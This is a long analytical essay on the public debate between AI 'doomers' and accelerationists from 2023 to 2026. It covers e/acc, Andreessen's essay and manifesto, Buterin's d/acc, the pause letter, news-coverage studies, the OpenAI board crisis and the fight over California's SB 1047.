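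In early December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now ran Extropic, an AI hardware start-up. According to Studio Dirt, the account had 67,100 followers by then, and e/acc still called itself leaderless. Verdon had once joked about his company, "If you knew what I was building, you'd try to ban it." Before December, readers of the founders' posts could not have taken his interest in the company into account.

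### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Marc Andreessen gave the movement's conclusions a much larger audience. He had co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word essay because, he told an interviewer, a "hysterical freakout" about AI had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

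Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, begins with what people stand to gain. Every child would have an infinitely patient tutor, every scientist a tireless collaborator, and AI might help to cure all diseases. He then uses an idea from economics to explain why so many people are frightened. When America banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell alcohol illegally at a high price. In the AI debate, Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, while his bootleggers are chief executives who want regulations that would keep out start-ups and free, open-source competitors.

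Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win. After the financial crisis of 2008, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which the big banks shaped to suit themselves, and by his account they became much larger. He thinks this can happen even when the Baptists are right about the danger. His argument is a serious objection to particular laws, since a licence that costs millions of dollars would hurt a small company more than a large one. But it doesn't refute the forecast, because a company can profit from a real danger.

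Andreessen goes further and suggests that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers. He writes that anyone with a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and later that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". One of his examples links to a Stanford report. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed the link and found researchers who had studied AI's benefits as well as its dangers. The same test would disqualify Andreessen, whose firm stands to gain if AI companies face fewer rules. Yampolskiy's 2021 catalogue had kept most of the insults apart from the arguments, but Andreessen questions his opponents' motives before and after he answers their arguments, and compares some of them to members of a cult.

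Andreessen mainly argues that the fear of AI killing everyone is a "category error". He says evolution made animals fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific and asks what observation would prove it wrong.

The question about evidence is reasonable, since nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether systems deceive their users or resist being switched off. The comparison to a toaster is a weaker argument. A chess program has no human desires, yet it takes its opponent's queen whenever that helps it win. Whether AI is dangerous depends on what it does, and a system that pursues a target effectively can do damage without being alive.

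Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, made a related objection in a written reply, arguing that people who build a system do not always control it. Ownership determines who is responsible for an accident but does not prevent one. Patel wrote that the engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down, and that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a pandemic. It remains disputed whether the coronavirus escaped from a laboratory, but the Chernobyl example is enough to support the argument.

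Patel also pointed out that Andreessen was describing something potentially more powerful than any human. If AI can cure every disease and take people to other stars, it is odd to compare it to a toaster when discussing its risks. Jacobs also noticed that AI is "infinitely compassionate" in the hopeful part of the essay but only code in the part about danger. Andreessen could answer that AI will be a very powerful tool with no will of its own, like a nuclear reactor, but it would then pose the kind of danger Patel described at Chernobyl.

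Andreessen had also warned that China might win the race to build AI. Patel replied that much of the harm from a Chinese win would come from China's likely neglect of alignment. If so, an American company that neglected alignment in order to win would lose much of the benefit of winning. Patel's premise about China is open to doubt, because a government that censors its citizens has strong reasons to want obedient AI.

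According to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen responded by permanently blocking Patel on Twitter. (The entry says that Patel was answering the manifesto of October, but the reply concerns the June essay.)

Some people who shared Andreessen's hopes were also unhappy with the essay. In *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, an investor at the venture capital firm Point Nine agreed "100%" with everything it said about AI's benefits and couldn't wait for AI tutors, but objected that the rest of the essay attacked people's motives instead of their arguments.

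Andreessen defended the essay at length, usually to friendly interviewers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the host generally agreed with him but tried to press him on the details. In *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, he responded to critics on subjects including AI escaping control and the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He has not changed his mind about what AI is, and in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a conversation his firm posted two years later, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discuss why AI is best understood as code and why fears about it resemble earlier fears about nuclear power.

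### The manifesto

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published a second text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which reads more like a creed than an essay. According to its encyclopedia entry, it makes about 108 statements in 5,200 words. A large share begin "We believe", and the text ends with a list of "Patron Saints". Beff Jezos and bayeslord come first on the list, followed by Pessimists Archive, which collects old panics about new technology (Andreessen, 2023). The list also includes Julian Simon, Nick Land and John Galt, the hero of a novel by Ayn Rand.

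The Techno-Optimist Manifesto argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that lasting growth has to come from technology because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, with the rest going to everyone else. He uses Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the combination of markets and technology, and says that it works for people.

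Even if Nordhaus is right, we can infer little about an unusually dangerous invention from an average over past ones. *Thoughts on Techno Optimism*, a set of notes on a more sympathetic response, singles out the claim that more technology will make the world better for humanity, which it calls surprisingly rare. That claim became harder to believe after the world wars, in which the industries that had raised living standards before 1914 produced weapons.

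A later section begins "We have enemies." In it, Andreessen writes that a "mass demoralization campaign" has been under way for six decades, "against technology and against life", and lists the names it uses. The first is "existential risk", ahead of "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "the limits of growth". The list thus treats a term for the possibility that everyone dies as a name for a campaign against life. It also combines disputes that had been separate. Someone who worries about superintelligence may love nuclear power and economic growth, as Shear did, but the manifesto places them in the same campaign as *The Limits to Growth*.

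Andreessen says that his enemies "are not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and he invites readers to become allies. But he goes beyond ordinary disagreement by also condemning the people who hold those ideas and their motives. He writes that they suffer from resentment, bitterness and rage, and that fashionable elites have a "nihilistic wish" for more suffering and death.

Andreessen insists that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy and that its followers are not utopians. Meyer (2023) disagreed on both points in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. That seems fair, since the manifesto attacks socialism and expects physical goods to become as cheap as pencils. James Pethokoukis, an economics writer who had just published a book on similar lines, said in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*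 that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. When Andreessen also posted the text on Substack, another admirer asked whether the ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status".

The best defence of the manifesto is that somebody had to state the case for technology loudly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), Andreessen and his business partner answered readers' questions, and their firm presented the essay as a challenge to prevailing pessimism. Andreessen's favourite example is nuclear power. President Nixon proposed a thousand American plants by 2000, but the country did not build them and went on burning fossil fuels. Nobody had to answer for the resulting deaths from air pollution, because they did not look like the result of a decision. People often overlook harm of this kind, and Andreessen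 is right to insist that it counts.

### What a year's delay would cost

The manifesto applies the same reasoning to AI. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," Andreessen writes, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". 404 Media reported this under the headline *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*. Regulation and deceleration are not quite the same, since a rule that prevented a major accident might speed up AI in the long run, but few readers would have considered the difference.

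The founders of e/acc had made the same underlying complaint on the podcast Moment of Zen, saying that "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside". That lost upside can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a policy that delayed this by one year would result in about 6 million more deaths, roughly the population of Denmark.

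About 8 billion people are alive, and extinction would kill all of them. The delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075,

which is 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,333. This is the inequality for a pause from earlier, with 8 billion lives as the loss *L* and 6 million as the cost of waiting *C*. The required reduction grows with the length of the delay and with the share of deaths that AI would prevent:

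| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Reduction needed for a one-year delay | Reduction needed for a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.075 points | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 0.375 points | 3.75 points |
| 100% | 0.75 points | 7.5 points |

For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5%, a one-year delay in the first row would have to remove only about a seventieth of that risk to be justified. For someone who puts it at 0.05%, even removing all of it would not be enough. Andreessen regards the risk as a category error, so in his view delay kills people and saves no one. His charge of murder therefore depends on the toaster argument of the June essay. If that argument leaves even a small chance of extinction that a delay could reduce, the deaths from delay cannot support the charge on their own, because the lives a delay might save also have to be counted.

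This calculation counts all deaths equally, although preventing a death usually means postponing it. If the people AI saved in a year lived ten years longer on average, the delay would mean the loss of 60 million years of life. If the average person alive today has 40 years left, 320 billion years would be lost in an extinction, and the required reduction falls to about 0.019 points. A cure for ageing would change that figure again, because people who died during the delay might then lose centuries of life, but so would everyone who died in an extinction. Counting future generations makes extinction far worse and the required reduction far smaller.

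Other omissions favour speed. AI could make people richer as well as healthier, and it could reduce other risks to humanity, such as engineered pandemics. If a delay would raise the risk from AI, as some opponents of a pause expect, the calculation has no break-even point.

The calculation also assumes that delaying AI research by a year delays cures by a year, which may be too strong an assumption. New drugs still need clinical trials, and hospitals are slow to change. Andreessen himself has come to stress this sort of friction. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argues that both utopians and doomers overestimate the pace of change, because the world is messy and has 8 billion people in it. If he is right, slowing the most advanced models by a year might delay cures by much less than a year. A policy could also exempt medicine. Meyer asked who was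 trying to slow AI in medicine, and why the manifesto ignored the deaths that AI might cause.

This doesn't make a delay obviously right. Nobody can measure a change of 0.075 percentage points in the probability of extinction, and if so small a change were enough, a hunch could justify delaying many inventions. Supporters of a delay need to explain what people would do with the extra year and why that would make AI safer. But the calculation does make the word "murder" hard to defend. Speeding up AI in a way that raises the risk of extinction by 0.1 points causes 8 million deaths on average. If slowing AI down is murder because of its expected victims, then so is speeding it up. Murder also ordinarily requires an intention to kill, which neither side has.

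### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took the harm done by delay as seriously as Andreessen did but reached a different conclusion. He published *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive. It opens with a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the dips during the world wars are visible but small beside the overall rise. He thinks American regulators are far too slow to approve drugs, and complains that bioethicists treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy but 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic.

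Buterin makes an exception of AI because he sees it as a new type of mind that may overtake humanity's. He compares this to humans surpassing monkeys rather than to an invention like the telephone. He argues that a superintelligent system could better achieve a very wide range of goals by acquiring Earth's plentiful resources and protecting itself from people who might switch it off. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI would kill everyone. He admits that the argument is speculative and has many steps, but notes that it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

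Buterin also disputes the idea that progress happens automatically. London's smog cleared and the ozone layer began to recover because people saw the damage and organised to repair it, for ozone through an international treaty. Solar panels became cheap after governments and companies, worried about the climate, funded research for decades. He credits these successes to deliberate action rather than to a "techno-capital machine".

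Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to accelerate technologies that make it easier to protect people rather than those that make it easier to attack them. Better air filters and faster vaccines would make a pandemic less dangerous whoever started it, and secure software reduces the need to chase every hacker. Such protection also spares people from having to obey a powerful authority. He compares it to the mountains that helped Switzerland, with very little central government, survive among stronger neighbours. He acknowledges that effective altruists had proposed much the same policy under the name "differential technology development".

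Defensive technology is not always distinguishable from offensive technology, since a tool that finds flaws in software helps both the person repairing it and the person breaking in. Buterin accepts this, and says that a principle can be useful even if its boundaries are unclear. A bigger difficulty is that his examples of recovery all took years, while a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might, as he says, leave no survivors.

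*My techno-optimism* is accordingly much less confident about superintelligence than about vaccines. Buterin fears that a single international body created to build superintelligence, as some have proposed, would become a world government. He asked people in nine social media polls whether they would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or everyone wait ten years. A majority preferred to wait in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. The voters were people who happened to see his posts, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion, but they suggest that plenty of technology enthusiasts would accept a delay under some conditions.

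The opposite proposal is to have many competing AIs that keep each other in check. Buterin doubts this balance would hold. Even at Ethereum, people had to work constantly to stop one supplier from dominating, and an AI that could improve itself might pull ahead permanently. He tentatively proposes that people merge with AI, starting with tools that keep a person involved at each step and perhaps ending with brain implants or uploaded minds. He concedes that the later stages "get weird", and many readers will find them harder to accept than a pause.

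Buterin also saw why e/acc appealed to the people who build AI. He wrote that the safety movement's main message to developers seemed to be that they should just stop, while e/acc's message was "you're already a hero just the way you are". He wanted to tell developers to build profitable things but choose more carefully which ones.

Nielsen praised Buterin in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) for combining ideas that people usually treat as opposed, such as going faster and being safe. Buterin's hosts noted in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that people in both camps had found his essay reasonable. He had told accelerationists that d/acc was a subspecies of e/acc, and effective altruists that it was a rebranding of one of their own ideas.

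## How the press sorted people into two camps, 2023 to 2024

By the time Buterin published his essay in November 2023, journalists had spent about eight months dividing the people who argued about AI into two camps. In the spring, the camps were people worried about harms AI was already causing and people worried about what more powerful systems might do later. By the autumn, they were "doomers" and "boomers", which left out people mainly worried about present harm.

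### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter. It called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. FLI wrote that companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter. The public heard from a few famous signers, such as Elon Musk, and could easily assume that the rest agreed with every line.

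For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, emailed 143 of the earliest signers of the letter calling for a pause, received 37 replies and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another professor thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

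They signed because they wanted other people to pay attention. Some hoped to alert regulators. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since none of them could safely slow down alone. A few signers feared extinction, including the software engineer James Koppel, who argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Many more talked about propaganda, fraud, lost jobs, the power of a few companies, or the badly paid workers who label data and screen violent posts. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said. Everyone who replied was also excited about some part of AI, such as drug discovery or the chance to understand intelligence.

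This was an unreviewed course paper, and about three-quarters of the people the students emailed did not reply. The interviews took place after weeks of public criticism of the letter, when signers had a reason to distance themselves from its more alarming passages. The paper therefore can't establish what share of all signers feared extinction. But a few signers like Vardi are enough to show that a signature was poor evidence of a high p(doom).

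### The extinction statement and p(doom)

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), the hundreds of signers included Bill Gates, the musician Grimes and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

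FLI had asked companies to stop doing something. The new statement named a danger but proposed no particular policy, so people building the technology as fast as they could were able to sign it. Altman's signature arguably made him a doomer in what he predicted, though not in the policies he supported.

Around the same time, asking people for their p(doom) became almost common even outside Silicon Valley. Lina Khan, a former head of America's Federal Trade Commission, was asked for hers. A single number is short and easy for an interviewer to compare with other people's, but it leaves out whatever good the person expects. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%, but one thinks AI will probably cure most diseases and the other thinks it will mainly produce better advertising. The first is far more optimistic about AI, yet a list of p(doom)s would rank them equally.

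### How dangerous AI looked in the news

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) measured how news coverage of AI changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles published in the six months before and the six months after the release by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. Software labelled each of the 49,120 sentences about AI with "semantic frames", the types of situation that words bring to mind. In the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", for example, "warning" indicates a situation with a speaker (the artists) and a topic (using the images). Counting frames reveals more than counting gloomy words because it records who is warning whom about what.

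The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. These figures imply that the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377. The later articles also mentioned AI more often, which gave each one more chances to include a danger frame. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other frames, so longer discussions of AI can't be the whole explanation.

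Two people then read 400 of the sentences that contained danger frames. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from before ChatGPT, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from afterwards. Much of the increase came from particular misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences describing vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31%.

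This was a real shift towards alarm, but more than half of the later articles contained no danger frame at all, and many of the dangers had nothing to do with extinction. Other research suggests that apocalyptic stories were memorable but not typical. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticizes a flood of doomsday scenarios and cites the June 2023 cover of TIME, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Yet Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies in which most researchers found AI coverage largely positive and focused on economics.

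Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied only the negative effects of AI reported in the news. They used a language model to extract 47,731 of these from English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, behind harms to society, legal rights, online content and people's thinking, but ahead of harm to the environment. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, found that three leading American newspapers were generally cautious and wrote more about AI's current effects than about speculative futures.

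So most reporters were not writing about a war between doomers and accelerationists. That story needed an event with characters, and OpenAI provided one.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helfrich noted in *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'* that the board did not elaborate. The company's president resigned in protest, more than 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman was set to return.

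The directors did not explain why they had fired Sam Altman, so other people offered explanations. On Saturday Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!", which Fortune (2023) took to mean that he saw the firing as a fight between accelerationists and doomers. On Sunday The Economist published *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), with the subtitle "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance", though the magazine acknowledged in the opening paragraph that the board's reasons were unclear. Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* soon repeated this interpretation in South Korea. Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) described an "accel/decel" split as central to the struggle. Early in 2024 a Prospect columnist wrote that the board had included several people who believed AI could destroy humanity and were known as doomers.

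The guess was sensible because two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had connections to effective altruism, as did many doomers. Fortune also pointed out that the tension was built into OpenAI, where a non-profit board responsible for benefiting humanity controlled a company that needed to make money.

A lawsuit produced better evidence. In 2024 Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, sued it and Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its non-profit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023 and one of the directors who voted to fire Altman. Before the vote, he wrote a memo for the other directors. On its first page, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition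 Transcript*, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever said that one or more of the independent directors had asked him to collect screenshots as evidence.

At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Toner testified that the cause was a pattern of behaviour rather than any single thing, and said it involved Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026).

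Sutskever and Toner were speaking long after the event, and both had reasons to justify a decision that had gone badly. But the directors did not make up the complaint about candour afterwards, since Sutskever wrote his memo before the firing and the board's only public explanation at the time also concerned candour.

Safety was still part of their reasoning. According to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among those goals. A board meant to control a dangerous technology relies on its chief executive for accurate information, so a director who fears AI has an especially strong reason to dismiss a chief executive she can't believe.

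Sun (2025), in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, concluded that the crisis was a failure of governance rather than a matter of ideology. Sun also reported that the board had seriously discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive. Anthropic's known concern about safety fits the story about doomers, but the company was also building some of the world's most advanced models, so a merger would have been an unlikely choice for a board trying to stop AI.

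The people involved did not fit the two camps well either. Altman, the supposed accelerationist, had signed the extinction statement six months earlier. Sutskever, the supposed doomer, changed his mind within days and signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he feared the company would be destroyed. Quillette opened its article about accelerators and decelerators with a joke implying that stock options had decided which side the employees took.

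On this evidence, the directors fired Altman mainly because they did not trust him, and their responsibility for safety made the lack of trust more serious. "Doomers against accelerationists" describes that decision poorly but fits the spectators better, since Andreessen and many others took one of those sides before they knew what the directors were complaining about.

### People without a camp

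The pause letter had also angered many researchers who were hardly friends of the AI industry. They studied harms such as biased software, bad working conditions and the concentration of power, and they objected that talk of future catastrophe was drawing attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. (When Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this fear on readers, they did not find the effect.)

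*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the start of an "identity-based conflict" between AI ethics researchers and alignment researchers, and calls the stereotypes of the two groups Ethics and Alignment. Ethics researchers complained that alignment researchers belittled their expertise, and that companies that had fired critics for raising present harms were now funding work on hypothetical ones. Alignment researchers complained that critics called them fearmongers or compared them to a religion instead of answering their arguments.

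The paper identifies one large underlying disagreement, about how likely people are to lose control of AI. People who think the chance is negligible will regard money spent on preventing it as wasted, while those who think it is high may regard work on biased software as futile in the face of disaster. But both groups distrust the AI companies, worry about competition between them and want them held accountable. Within each group, people also disagree about much else, including whether AI will soon be able to do most jobs and whether fear of extinction helps the companies by making their products sound powerful.

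The paper calls the division a "false binary" and warns that people who accept it could make it true. When everyone who shares one opinion also shares a second and a third, there are fewer people whom both sides trust. The paper says that the media exaggerated the conflict but does not measure by how much. Even if the binary was false, people were evidently afraid of the hostility, since the paper withholds some of its references and the names of everyone who commented on drafts because the topic was so sensitive.

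Press accounts of doomers and boomers left out ethics researchers, some of whom thought the two camps belonged together. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of ideas that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which stresses duties to people in the far future. The Prospect columnist used the term to explain both doomers and accelerationists, since both claim to be acting for countless future humans, and then discussed biased software and whose writing companies use to train their models.

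People who doubted AI's power fit neither camp. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* summarises a view associated with the psychologist Gary Marcus, that making language models bigger was bringing diminishing returns, that their limits were permanent, and that investors would probably never get their money back. On this view, superintelligence is too remote to save or destroy anyone. The claim about permanent limits had prominent supporters at the time, but AI's progress since then has made it hard to defend. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer, another sceptic, complained that arguments that AI would bring extermination or utopia were "a dime a dozen" in the press.

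A person can also think that AI is very important without expecting either of those outcomes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call their version of this view "AI as normal technology". They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything because factories and offices had to reorganise around it. They expect people to stay in control of AI and to manage its dangers much as they manage those of other technologies. Someone who agrees with them will have a low p(doom), so a reporter with two categories might call that person an optimist, even though they reject both the accelerationists' hopes and the doomers' fears.

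### Three sides, four narratives or three debates

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a LessWrong post from 2023, argues that two camps are one too few. It divides the experts into doomers, boosters (such as Andreessen) and realists, who worry about what powerful people will do with AI. On each major question, two of these groups agree against the third:

| Question | Doomers | Boosters | Realists |
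|---|---|---|---|
| Is too little regulation a bigger danger than too much? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should extinction be a major worry now? | Yes | No | No |
| Could AGI arrive within a few years? | Yes | Yes | No |

The 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto was hard to follow because two debaters on the same side made arguments that did not fit together. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that AI research posed an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them. LeCun argued that AI would do enormous good and that engineers could solve its problems. Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence any time soon, and thought lost jobs and disinformation mattered more.

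Readers of the post soon named people who did not fit its three camps. Bengio worries about both extinction and the abuse of power. Altman would probably give a doomer's answer to all three questions, and one reader suggested that he differs from Yudkowsky mainly over how hard the problem is to solve. Adding that as a fourth yes-or-no question would allow 16 possible sets of answers, of which the three camps cover only three. The writer accepted much of this and said the post was meant to explain the argument to friends and family, for whom fewer groups are better.

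*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) found nearly the same three groups by analysing manifesto-style texts. This supports the scheme somewhat, although people who write manifestos are probably more consistent than people who don't.

Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, propose four narratives. The first is that AI poses an existential risk. The second, which they call effective accelerationist, is that this risk is roughly zero and the benefits are huge. The third is that deepfake pornography, inequality and environmental damage are more pressing than speculation about extinction. In the fourth, "balanced risks", present and existential dangers are both serious, and the aim is to find policies that address them together. According to the Hertie School, where one of the researchers works, the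 team is concerned that dominant narratives may serve commercial or political interests and crowd out less powerful people.

The fourth narrative includes people like Bengio, who worry about both present and future harms. But the list is a proposal, and Gilardi and colleagues did not count how many people hold each view. Altman's position, that AI might kill everyone and that his company should build it, is again missing, as is Marcus's doubt that the technology will amount to much.

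Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) sorted arguments rather than people in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They collected 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, mostly from before 2024. Their software compared the contexts in which words appeared and grouped related words into topics, such as job losses or killer robots. They also used these topics to guide 57 interviews with people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

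They found three main debates. The first, about method, is whether AI should follow rules that experts design or learn from ever larger amounts of data. The second, about mind, is whether AI is a tool or something more like a colleague. The third, which they call morality, is whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Only the third resembles the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists, but the other two affect it. Someone who thinks that learning from data has nearly reached its limits has little reason to expect superintelligence, and so little reason to fear it or hurry towards it. Andreessen drew on the debate about mind when he compared AI to a toaster to argue against slowing it down.

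The interviews also contain some of the best evidence for two camps. When people discussed moral questions, they tended to stress either the benefits of AI or its risks, but not both. Many others avoided the subject, and one man said he switched off whenever he heard a word like "catastrophic". A manager called Diana did not fit the pattern. She said of a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time." Most interviewees had attended online events on LinkedIn, so they may not represent the field. The study did not measure what they thought of people who disagreed with them, so it did not directly test whether the camps were rival identities.

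Anthis and colleagues think complicated messages lose their details as they spread. An activist may say that superintelligence is coming, so governments must regulate it, but investors may hear only that superintelligence is coming. The main example Anthis and colleagues give is Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.

### The case for two camps

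Journalists had good reasons to write about doomers and accelerationists, since the groups existed and had named themselves. Thousands of people followed Beff Jezos, Andreessen cheered for e/acc during the chaos at OpenAI, and the man who briefly replaced Altman had called himself a doomer. A reporter who left this out would have missed something that mattered to the people building the technology. The Prospect columnist similarly defended explaining the two schools as a guide to the questions dominating discussion inside AI companies.

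Many political choices also have two sides, however many opinions lie behind them. A legislator can vote for or against a bill, and a company can release a model this month or wait. If most arguments about AI eventually lead to a decision about whether to go faster or slower, two camps may be a crude but useful summary, and a newspaper reader with five minutes may learn more from it than from a table of 16 positions.

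The University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, a version of Helfrich's article, nevertheless calls the two camps "overly simplistic" and a possible distraction. For example, a reporter could accurately have divided people by whether they signed the pause letter, but it was a mistake to assume that the signers also shared a forecast. Koppel and Vardi took the same side on the letter, but Koppel feared extinction and Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger". They might well have disagreed about a bill on biased software or a treaty to halt superintelligence.

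## The labels in lawmaking and government, 2024 to mid-2026

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that gave politicians their first real chance to vote on measures against the dangers doomers feared. Over the next two years, American and European governments made several more decisions about AI while people around them argued over who was a pessimist.

### California's SB 1047

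Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Developers would have had to test these models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". They would also have faced annual audits and had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024).

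Andrew Ng, who had once compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, said some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but this one was not. He and other critics thought the law should govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. A developer who gives a model away can't control how others modify it, so the threat of a lawsuit might stop companies from releasing open models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, agreed with the aim of making developers accountable but pointed out that charities and groups of researchers also train large models.

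The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* revived the argument about precaution. Its signers complained that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. Wiener denied this, saying that California's attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe happened after a developer had skipped its safety evaluation or taken no steps to reduce a catastrophic risk. The bill's "unreasonable risk" standard is weaker than a guarantee, though nobody could be sure how a court would interpret it.

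Supporters called the bill modest. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, said most companies were already testing their models to comply with an order from President Biden. He added that a later president could cancel an order but not a state law. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office.

The labels were common in the public argument over the bill. Goldman wrote that the dispute looked at first glance like a clash between doomers and accelerationists, and Wiener compared it to the gang war in *West Side Story*. When someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things," which attributed the bill to the movement without saying what was wrong with it.

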